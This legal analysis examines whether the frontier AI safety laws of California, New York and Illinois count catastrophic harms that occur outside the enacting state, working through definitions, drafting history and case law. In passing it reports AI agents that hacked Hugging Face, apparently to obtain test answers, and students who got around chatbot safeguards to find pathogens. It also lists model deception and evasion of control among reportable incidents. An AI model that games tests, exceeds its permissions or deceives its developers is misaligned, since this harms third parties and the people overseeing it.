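# Out-of-state harms and the territorial reach of US state frontier AI laws

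## The three state laws and the questions about their reach

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The laws require the companies that build these models to publish plans for managing the risk of a catastrophe, follow those plans, and report certain incidents to the state. All three define a catastrophe by a number of victims or a sum of money, and none specifies a location. Whether a disaster in Ohio or France counts under these laws is therefore open to argument, as is how far they can bind a company based elsewhere.

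California enacted the first of the three laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a survey of state AI laws by Center Forward (2026).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that rewrites a law just signed. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, and the rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

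Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and to undergo an audit do not apply until January 1, 2028. Only California's law is in force through the end of 2026.

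*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported the Illinois signing as a step toward a state-driven national standard. Much of the wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's statute, which is available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

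### What the laws require

A developer's duties depend on how much computation it uses to train a model and on its revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

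All three laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. This harm threshold determines which dangers a company's safety plan must address and, in part, which events the company must report to the state. Whether a company must write a plan depends on computing power and revenue.

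A large developer must write a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from models used only in-house. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

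None of this sets a level of safety that companies must meet. Staff of a California State Assembly committee noted in their analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's text is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them.

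Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The state keeps those summaries confidential.

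Then there are incident reports, which all frontier developers owe. An event is a "critical safety incident" in any of four cases:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

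The clauses on weights and loss of control require only one injured person, so the question of where a victim must be can arise well below the threshold of 50.

Illinois also requires an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party, with no financial interest on either side, to examine whether it has complied with the framework and transparency duties. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. According to Dunne, no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

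The laws also differ in some smaller duties. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but New York's act has no such provision.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
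|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
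| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### What the state can punish

In each state the attorney general sues for these penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The New York office and the Illinois agency can also levy $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement. The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but they face no fine under these clauses if they fail to do so.

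Under these clauses, a company can be penalized only for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failing to report an incident, failing to follow its own framework or, in Illinois, failing to get the audit done. Causing a catastrophe is not itself punishable, so a company whose model helped to kill a thousand people would owe nothing under these clauses if it had published a compliant framework, followed it, filed truthful documents and reported on time. It could owe $1 million for not publishing a framework, even if its model had hurt nobody.

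*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

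An incident in July 2026 showed how little of this concerns harm as such. About 700 autonomous AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That is unsurprising, since Hugging Face itself reported five customer datasets accessed and no injuries. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California later in August to strengthen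 the law.

California sued OpenAI over the attack anyway. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a complaint alleging violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeking to end a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The core accusation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents from investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

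Bonta seeks a penalty of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but the suit also asks for injunctions, restitution and the surrender of profits. SB 53's penalty clause provides for none of those, but the act leaves room for such suits because its duties add to those in other laws. Whether a state can hold a developer to account for deaths outside its borders therefore also depends on nuisance, consumer protection and injury law, each of which has its own territorial limits.

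### An outdated version of New York's law

Many summaries of the RAISE Act written in 2025 describe a text that has since been replaced. The version that passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and required more than disclosure. A summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), for instance, said the act would bar the release of models that pose certain risks, which was a fair account in July 2025. The chapter amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and omits the ban.

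*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an otherwise careful guide to the Illinois act, gives New York a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, figures that apparently come from the repealed version of New York's act. The amended act sets the threshold at more than fifty people and defines a frontier model by computing operations alone. The phrase "critical harm" was also repealed, so an argument about New York's reach that relies on it is about the old law.

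### Three separate questions

Suppose a company in Texas trains a frontier model and people in New York use it. Someone uses the model to make and release a pathogen, which kills 60 people in Ohio. The question of whether New York's law "reaches" this disaster could mean three things.

One question is whether the Ohio deaths count toward the harm threshold, which depends on how the words "people" and "property" in the definition are read. If the deaths count, the Texas company's framework must address risks of this kind wherever the victims might live, and the company must report the deaths to New York within 72 hours. If only deaths in New York count, the release in Ohio does not cross the threshold.

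Another question is whether the law binds the Texas company at all, and the three statutes differ on this. Section 1425 of New York's General Business Law limits the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause. Illinois uses words similar to New York's, but only in the rule about who must file a disclosure statement.

The third question is whether the US Constitution lets New York do this, assuming the deaths count and the act covers the company.

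The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A court could hold that deaths anywhere count, but that the act does not cover the company because nobody develops, deploys or runs the model in New York. It could also hold that the company has every duty in the act but needs to consider only New Yorkers when performing them. And a statute whose text clearly gives it a wide reach can be unconstitutional because of that reach.

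Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will run their most advanced models in those states and everywhere else. That is probably right, but the laws would have this practical influence even if they counted only in-state deaths. A framework that a company publishes on its website for Illinois regulators is also available to readers in Ohio.

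### Two legal doctrines

The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting statutes. Courts assume that a state law does not govern events outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should. The presumption bears on both whose deaths count under a law and which companies have duties under it. It does not determine what a state has the power to do, so if a court relies on it to read a law narrowly, the legislature can still amend the law with clearer language.

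The dormant commerce clause is a limit on state laws that courts infer from the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over commerce among the states. It is called "dormant" because it applies even where Congress has passed nothing. The limit is strictest for laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. A law that treats both alike can still fail under Pike balancing, the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Clearer drafting cannot save a law that fails, though Congress can authorize what the clause would otherwise forbid. How far the doctrine still limits a law whose effects fall mostly in other states depends largely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

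## The view that harm counts wherever it occurs

The simplest answer to the Ohio example is that its 60 people exceed the threshold of 50. On this view, the unlimited reading, harm counts toward the threshold wherever it occurs, because the three legislatures did not specify where it must occur. The argument rests mostly on wording, with some support from how drafters changed the texts between 2024 and 2026.

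### The definition, phrase by phrase

California's definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. It covers "a foreseeable and material risk", so it applies before anyone has died. A company that tests a model before release can estimate how many people an engineered virus might kill, but it can rarely estimate where they will be. The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and that developer can be any "person", but neither phrase specifies a location.

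The human harm is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and "people" is one of the most general words for human beings. The legislature could have used a narrower word, such as "residents" or "consumers", and it used "Californians" elsewhere in the same bill, in a finding about the benefits of AI.

The alternative is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The legislature defined property separately, as "tangible or intangible property", without specifying where it must be. Intangible property often has no obvious location, so counting only losses in California would require a rule for deciding where a stolen cryptocurrency balance is, for example, and SB 53 has no such rule.

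The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

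The drafters did not specify where the weapon must go off, where the attack must do damage or where the escaped model must be running. A cyberattack can easily involve an attacker, servers and victims in three different countries.

California's legislature wrote the definition twice. The whistleblower chapter, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, repeats it with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", which extends the protections to employees worried about smaller models. That chapter also treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to property damage, whereas the main chapter requires death or bodily injury. Although the drafters made these changes, neither version of the definition specifies where the victims must be.

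Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version of the main definition virtually identical to California's and New York's, so an argument from this wording is equally strong in all three states. The argument's obvious weakness is the presumption against extraterritoriality, which is the main support for the in-state reading, the view that only harm inside the enacting state counts.

### The exclusions

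The drafters limited the definition with four exclusions, none of which concerns place. The definition does not cover risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also does not cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Section 22757.16 separately provides that a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a falling share price cannot make an incident catastrophic. New York and Illinois have the same four exclusions.

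Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*. When a legislature lists some exceptions, courts tend to assume that it wanted no others. The inference has some force here because the list was drafted carefully enough to account for a billion-dollar fall in a company's share price. But these exclusions deal with what kind of loss counts and who is responsible for it, and a legislature can decide both without considering where the harm occurs.

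The exclusion for federal activity supports the unlimited reading more directly. For example, a federal agency might let a frontier model run a cyberattack on an enemy's power grid without human supervision, causing a blackout that kills more than 50 people abroad. If deaths abroad did not count, the definition would not cover this attack and no exclusion would be needed. Courts prefer readings that give every clause some effect, and the federal government seldom does anything lawful that would kill 50 people inside California. But the clause would still have some effect on a narrower reading, since it could cover work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in California. The drafters may also have wanted to avoid interfering with the federal government, as they did when they made SB 53 yield to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it.

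The legislature added the exclusions late in the process, as concessions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists thirteen ways in which the legislature had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. It had raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the audit requirement, but none of the listed changes limited the harm to California.

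The opponents do not appear to have asked for that either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments, and the staff reproduced much of their letter. They objected to the focus on large companies, the treatment of firms that modify other people's models, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the size of the fines. They had strong reasons to want a narrower law and had already got it narrowed considerably, so the fact that they did not complain about deaths in other states suggests that they saw no problem there. It could also mean that nobody on either side had thought about it.

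### Where the laws do name a place

The best evidence for the unlimited reading comes from New York. Section 1425, in the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The legislature plainly considered territory, and it applied the limit to models rather than to harms.

Other provisions also refer to the state. The exemption for academic research covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State. Large developers must file a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state, and the statement must list each office they have there. So the article specifies a location for models, universities and offices, but not for deaths or injuries. Courts generally assume that a legislature which puts a limit in one part of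 a statute and omits it from another did so on purpose.

This gives a coherent result in the Ohio example. New York's act covers the Texas company's model because people in New York use it, and the 60 deaths count because they are deaths of people. Even without a rule about where the victims live, section 1425 excludes models with no connection to New York.

A sceptic could argue that section 1425 shows the legislature was worried about reaching too far, and that it may not have meant to count casualties in, for example, France. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the section could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause. But if the legislature wanted that protection, it pursued it by requiring a link between the model and the state. It did not also require a link between the victims and the state,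 which would have taken only a few more words.

SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1425. *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Gluck, 2026) lists this difference first among the divergences between the two laws. One can argue that California's act reaches further than New York's because it has no territorial limit on either models or victims. This is a fair description of the text, but weaker evidence of what California's lawmakers intended.

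New York's clause was already in the bill that its legislature passed in June 2025, about three months before the California hearing. The California committee's staff compared the two states' bills without mentioning the clause, but they apparently used an earlier print of New York's bill, because they credited it with whistleblower protections that the June version no longer contained. There is therefore little basis for saying that California considered New York's territorial limit and rejected it.

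Illinois is a better test. Whoever drafted SB 315 had evidently read New York's amended article, because section 18 of the Illinois act, on disclosure statements, follows New York's section 1428 nearly word for word, including the phrase about developing, deploying or operating a model "in whole or in part" in the state. Yet the enrolled act published by the Illinois General Assembly has no counterpart to section 1425. Its other sections deal with safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, federal equivalents, whistleblowers, penalties and a ban on local regulation, and none restricts the act to models or harm in Illinois.

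The Illinois legislature therefore copied the narrow territorial phrase but not the general one. Of all the choices in these three laws, this omission looks most like a deliberate decision against a general territorial limit. But the omitted limit applied to models, and the legislature may have left it out by oversight or because it believed every Illinois statute has a territorial limit anyway.

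### How the wording developed

The definition derives from "critical harm" in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis, describes the term as it stood that June. It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model's autonomous conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity also counted.

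The staff's summary of SB 1047 includes no requirement about where the harms occur. But a summary can leave out qualifications, and the part on cyberattacks depended on the term "critical infrastructure", whose definition could have included a territorial limit. SB 1047 is therefore only moderate evidence that the drafters started without such a limit.

New York's record is clearer. As introduced in March 2025, the RAISE Act set the threshold for critical harm at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the copy on the New York State Senate's website. It did not specify where the victims had to be, and it had no scope clause. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included one.

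Legislators also narrowed the definition of critical harm between those two versions. The March text covered crimes by a model acting with "limited human intervention", while the June text required "no meaningful human intervention". The March text also held a developer responsible for harm that a human inflicted with a model's help if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the human's conduct be a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and that better design or security could have prevented it.

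Within a few months, New York's legislators narrowed the bill's definition of harm by requiring a closer causal link and wrote a territorial limit for models. Both versions of the bill based the price of computing power on the market for cloud computing "in the United States", but neither specified where the victims had to be. The 2026 chapter amendment kept the scope clause word for word.

| Text | Casualties | Property damage | Crimes by an autonomous model | Territorial limit |
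|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 (committee summary) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Serious or violent felony under the Penal Code | None in the summary |
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Crime specified in the penal law | None |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Crime specified in the penal law | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
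| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | None |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Same as June 2025 |
| SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Only for the disclosure statement |

Over these two years drafters halved the required number of victims, doubled the required sum of money and rewrote the list of crimes, but there is no sign that any of them proposed specifying where the victims must be. This omission should not be counted as six separate decisions, because the later texts copy the earlier ones. New York's findings even repeat California's remark about the value of AI for forecasting wildfires. A single early omission that nobody revisited would explain the whole table. New York's changes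 between March and June 2025 deserve more weight than the rest, because the legislature was considering territory when it made them.

### Findings, purposes and committee papers

The California legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 mention "Californians" once, as the people who will benefit from AI in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. In the findings about danger, the legislature wrote of protecting "the public", of threats to "public safety" and of "collective safety". The ten findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adapt California's, replacing "Californians" with "New Yorkers". The passages about risk contain no place names in either state's findings. Illinois enacted no findings.

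This fits the unlimited reading but gives it little support. A state legislature that writes about "the public" may well mean the public of its own state, and drafters do not usually choose each word of a preamble with litigation in mind.

Section 5(b) of SB 53 also requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The Illinois act has no similar clause, and none of the ten sections of New York's article appears to be devoted to liberal construction. California's clause helps only once a court has decided what the act's purposes are. One purpose stated in the findings is to create more transparency, and a definition that counts more victims produces more disclosure. On that basis, a California court should resolve a real doubt about the word "people" in favor of the wider meaning. But a judge who thought the purpose was to protect Californians could apply the same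 clause and still limit the definition to harm in California.

The committee papers show that the people who worked on these bills were worried about more than local harm. The SB 1047 staff quoted, more than once, a warning by current and former AI company employees that loss of control could result in human extinction. The SB 53 staff described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots got around the safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also discussed attacks on power grids. It is hard to believe that people with these dangers in mind wanted developers to count only deaths in California.

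Governor Newsom took a similar view in his message vetoing SB 1047. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's potential implications for national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He later signed SB 53. The SB 1047 veto message is weak evidence of what a phrase in SB 53 means, but it shows that he thought the state could properly concern itself with more than harm to its own residents.

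None of these papers addresses where the harm must occur, and they are unreliable on details of wording. The SB 53 analysis gives the property threshold in two different forms, one apparently left over from an earlier draft, and its opening summary mentions deaths but not serious injuries. A court could fairly cite it for the kinds of disaster that lawmakers feared, but it is poor evidence of whether they deliberately wrote "people" rather than "people in California".

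### Signs of a narrower meaning

Some features of the laws weigh against this view. The emergency agencies that receive incident reports in California and Illinois ordinarily handle in-state emergencies. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, can do little for people injured in Ohio. The California and Illinois statutes also allow copies of the reports to go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but don't mention other states' governments. If lawmakers had expected reports about deaths in other states, one might expect them to have allowed the reports to be shared with those states. New York's list is wider, since its office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

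According to the findings, incident reports let the government monitor what happens when dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. If a model has caused deaths in Ohio, people in Sacramento are using the same model, so a report is useful to California even if every victim lived elsewhere. Under a separate rule for emergencies, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must, within 24 hours, notify an authority "with jurisdiction" that is appropriate to the incident. That authority need not be in California, and for a release in Ohio, an Ohio agency would be the obvious choice.

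The rules on federal equivalents also count against reading the reports mainly as a way to summon a state's own rescue services. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, and the act expressly allows this even if the federal rule sends no reports to California. Illinois has the same provision. A legislature that wanted the reports mainly for its rescue services would hardly have agreed to go without them. The committee staff wrote that the arrangement might lay the groundwork for a national standard. This argument does not apply to New York, where a developer that takes the federal route must still send the state a copy of each report.

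The list of crimes is a harder problem. An autonomous model's conduct counts if it "would constitute the crime of murder" or one of the other named crimes, and the drafters did not specify whose criminal law applies. The choice can matter because assault requires an injury in New York but not in California. A court in California would probably apply California law. A state's criminal law usually covers only offenses with some connection to that state, so a developer could argue that a killing that took place entirely in Ohio would not be murder under California law and therefore cannot count.

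The drafting history weakens this argument. SB 1047 and the 2025 versions of the RAISE Act tied the crimes to a particular state's code, but the enacted laws do not. New York's legislature removed its reference to "the penal law" when it adopted California's wording. The remaining wording reads like a description of a type of conduct, which a court can apply to events in Ohio as easily as to events in Albany. The court must already imagine that a human did what the machine did, and it is no harder to imagine that the act took place in its own state. The argument would in any case affect only conduct that has to match one of the named crimes. The pathogen in the Ohio example falls under the weapons clause, which does not depend on criminal law.

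## The view that only harm inside the state counts

A court that applied the presumption against extraterritoriality could adopt the in-state reading rather than the unlimited one. "More than 50 people" in SB 53 would then mean more than 50 people in California, and the same threshold in the New York and Illinois acts would count only people in the state that enacted each one.

No court has ruled on the in-state reading, and nobody appears to have published it as an interpretation of these three laws. A developer could argue for it, most likely when an attorney general seeks a penalty for a report that the company did not file. Under this reading, an incident that killed 40 people in each of the three states, 120 in total, would not cross the threshold in any of them. That result is awkward, but it does not make the reading wrong, since laws that stop at a state line often leave such gaps.

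On this view, a harm counts only if it occurs inside the state, whoever the victims are. Under New York's act, the death of an Ohio tourist in Manhattan would count, but the death of a New Yorker in Cleveland would not.

### The presumption varies by state

William Dodge's *Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality in State Law* (2020) surveys the rules of all 50 states. Twenty apply a presumption that their own statutes do not reach beyond the state's borders. Nearly as many have rejected such a presumption and rely on ordinary interpretation, and the position is unclear in the rest. The federal presumption that the US Supreme Court applies to acts of Congress does not govern state statutes. Dodge argues that states do not need their own presumptions because they already have rules for choosing between two states' laws. But the highest courts of California, New York and Illinois have endorsed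 one, so a developer could invoke it in each of those states.

State presumptions can also work differently from the federal one, which has two steps. A federal court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant a statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it asks whether the conduct at the center of the statute, its "focus", took place in the United States. If it did, the case is domestic and the presumption does not bar it.

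*State Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality Apply to State Statutes*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, describes *Renel v. Drexel Chemical Co.*, a Tennessee case in which 165 sugar cane workers in the Dominican Republic sued the Tennessee manufacturer of the herbicides they blamed for their injuries. The workers argued that the state's product liability act was about the manufacturer's conduct, wherever the injuries occurred. The majority held this irrelevant because, in its view, Tennessee's presumption has no second step. A dissenting judge thought the real issue was whether enough had happened in Tennessee to make the case domestic.

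The same disagreement could decide a case about frontier AI. If the test has a second step, a state can concede that its act does not apply outside the state and still argue that the act's focus is what a developer publishes and reports. Without that step, the developer only has to show that the legislature did not clearly cover harm outside the state.

### California

California's rule comes from *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), a case about an injured cannery worker. The North Alaska Salmon Company had its main office in San Francisco and packed fish in Alaska. It hired Oscar Anderson in San Francisco for the 1914 season. He was injured in Alaska, and California's Industrial Accident Commission awarded him compensation. The state supreme court at first upheld the award but reversed its decision after rehearing the case, as Justice Sloss explained in the 1916 opinion.

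The compensation act listed the conditions for liability without mentioning the place of injury. Sloss assumed that the legislature had the power to cover injuries outside the state and considered only whether it had meant to. He wrote that courts should not find such an intention unless it is "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from an act's language, purpose, subject matter or history. He found no such intention, and the court annulled the award. The next year, in *Kruse v. Pillsbury*, an opinion by Melvin (1917), the court applied the rule to a sailor who had died aboard a steamer in Washington State.

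A developer could make good use of Anderson's case. The employer was headquartered in California and hired there, yet the court held the legislature's silence about the place of injury against the worker. Some parts of the compensation act, such as those on safety rules and accident investigations, expressly applied only to California. Sloss inferred that the compensation provisions were local too, because they belonged to the same scheme, though he did not insist on the point. The opposite inference supports the unlimited reading. By Sloss's logic, section 1425 of New York's act, which requires a link between the model and the state, could be evidence that the legislature thought of the whole act as local.

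In 1915, after Anderson's injury, the legislature amended the act to cover some injuries outside California, which suggested that the original did not. Legislatures have often added such language when they wanted a law to reach further. The 1916 decision was about what the legislature intended, not what it had the power to do. In *Alaska Packers* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California award, under a later compensation statute, to another cannery worker who had signed on in San Francisco and was injured in Alaska. A developer could argue that if California's lawmakers had wanted to count deaths in Ohio, they would have said so.

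The modern authority is the California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011). Three instructors, two from Colorado and one from Arizona, trained customers of Oracle, a software company headquartered in California. They worked mainly in their home states, but each spent 20 to 110 days in California over about three years. Oracle had treated them as exempt from overtime rules, and they sued for overtime pay.

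The nonresident workers won their claims for full days and weeks worked in California. The state's labor code covers "any work" and "any employee", and the court held that this broad wording was not ambiguous just because it did not distinguish residents from visitors. The legislature knew how to make exceptions for nonresidents and had not made one here.

The instructors lost their claims for work in other states. They had missed the deadline for suing under the federal overtime law, so they relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that another law makes unlawful. The court found no sign that the legislature meant the Unfair Competition Law to operate outside California, so it applied the presumption in full.

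The court then looked at where the unlawful act occurred. Both sides agreed that Oracle's decision to classify the instructors as exempt was made mostly at its headquarters in Redwood Shores. The court held that this was not enough, because the unlawful act was failing to pay overtime, and misclassification is not unlawful "in the abstract". It added that the law might conceivably have applied if Oracle had paid the wages from California, but the agreed facts did not cover that.

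*Sullivan* is a mixed precedent for a developer. It confirms that the presumption still applies, and that a general statute does not apply to a California company's conduct everywhere. But the court did not consider where the instructors lived or felt the loss of their wages. *More on Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), a post on the California law blog UCL Practitioner, commented that the decision did not narrow the prevailing view of how far the Unfair Competition Law reaches. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on the same statute, so where the company's alleged acts occurred may matter in that case too.

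Two related principles help the developer a little. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Golden State boundaries*, California courts also presume that the legislature acts with domestic concerns in mind and tries to avoid unintended conflicts with other states, as the state supreme court said in *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020). In *Sullivan*, the same court said it would avoid an interpretation that raised serious constitutional questions if the text reasonably allowed another. "People" can reasonably mean "people here", so a court could adopt that reading on this ground, but only if it had real doubts about California's power to count deaths elsewhere. In *Sullivan*, the court was not persuaded that Oracle had raised any constitutional doubts.

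### New York

The RAISE Act is part of New York's General Business Law, and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has already read another provision of that law narrowly. Section 349 forbids deceptive business practices "in this state". The court decided two cases under it in *Goshen v. Mut. Life Ins. Co* (2002). Paul Goshen, a Florida resident, had bought a life insurance policy there on the promise that investment income would eventually pay the premiums. He accused the insurer, which had extensive ties to New York, of inflating the projected returns. In the other case, internet subscribers inside and outside New York said their service was much slower than advertised.

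Both groups of outsiders lost, and the court revived only the New York subscribers' claims. It held that the transaction in which the consumer is deceived must take place in New York, and that devising the scheme there is not enough. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the state court's reasons in *Kaufman v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc* (2012), in which a Nevada customer complained about a $2 invoice fee that the radio company collected in New York. In *Goshen* the state court had worried that a broader interpretation could lead to "nationwide, if not global application" of section 349 and interfere with other states' power to regulate their own markets. It also said that the parties' residence was not decisive, so a Floridian deceived in New York could have sued.

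A developer would argue much the same about the RAISE Act, that counting deaths everywhere turns a New York statute into a global one. *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), decided by the New York Appellate Division, First Department, makes it harder for the state to reply that *Goshen* was only about private lawsuits. The attorney general had challenged the company's cumbersome process for canceling subscriptions. The out-of-state customers had dealt with representatives in the Philippines, whom the company supervised from New York. The court held that the attorney general could not base claims on those customers and rejected her argument that *Goshen*'s territorial limit did not apply to her. The ruling matters for the RAISE Act because only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties.

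The resemblance is limited, however, because the statute in *Goshen* contained the words "in this state". The definition of catastrophic risk has no such words, and the RAISE Act's closest equivalent, section 1425, applies to models.

The better New York argument comes from a later change to section 349. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, as it stood in February 2026, lets the attorney general sue a person within the state over business that the person conducts outside it. The RAISE amendment became law only weeks later and has no comparable sentence. So New York's lawmakers had a recent example, in the same code, of how to extend a law across the state line explicitly. But the example concerns where business takes place and does not show how they would have described victims.

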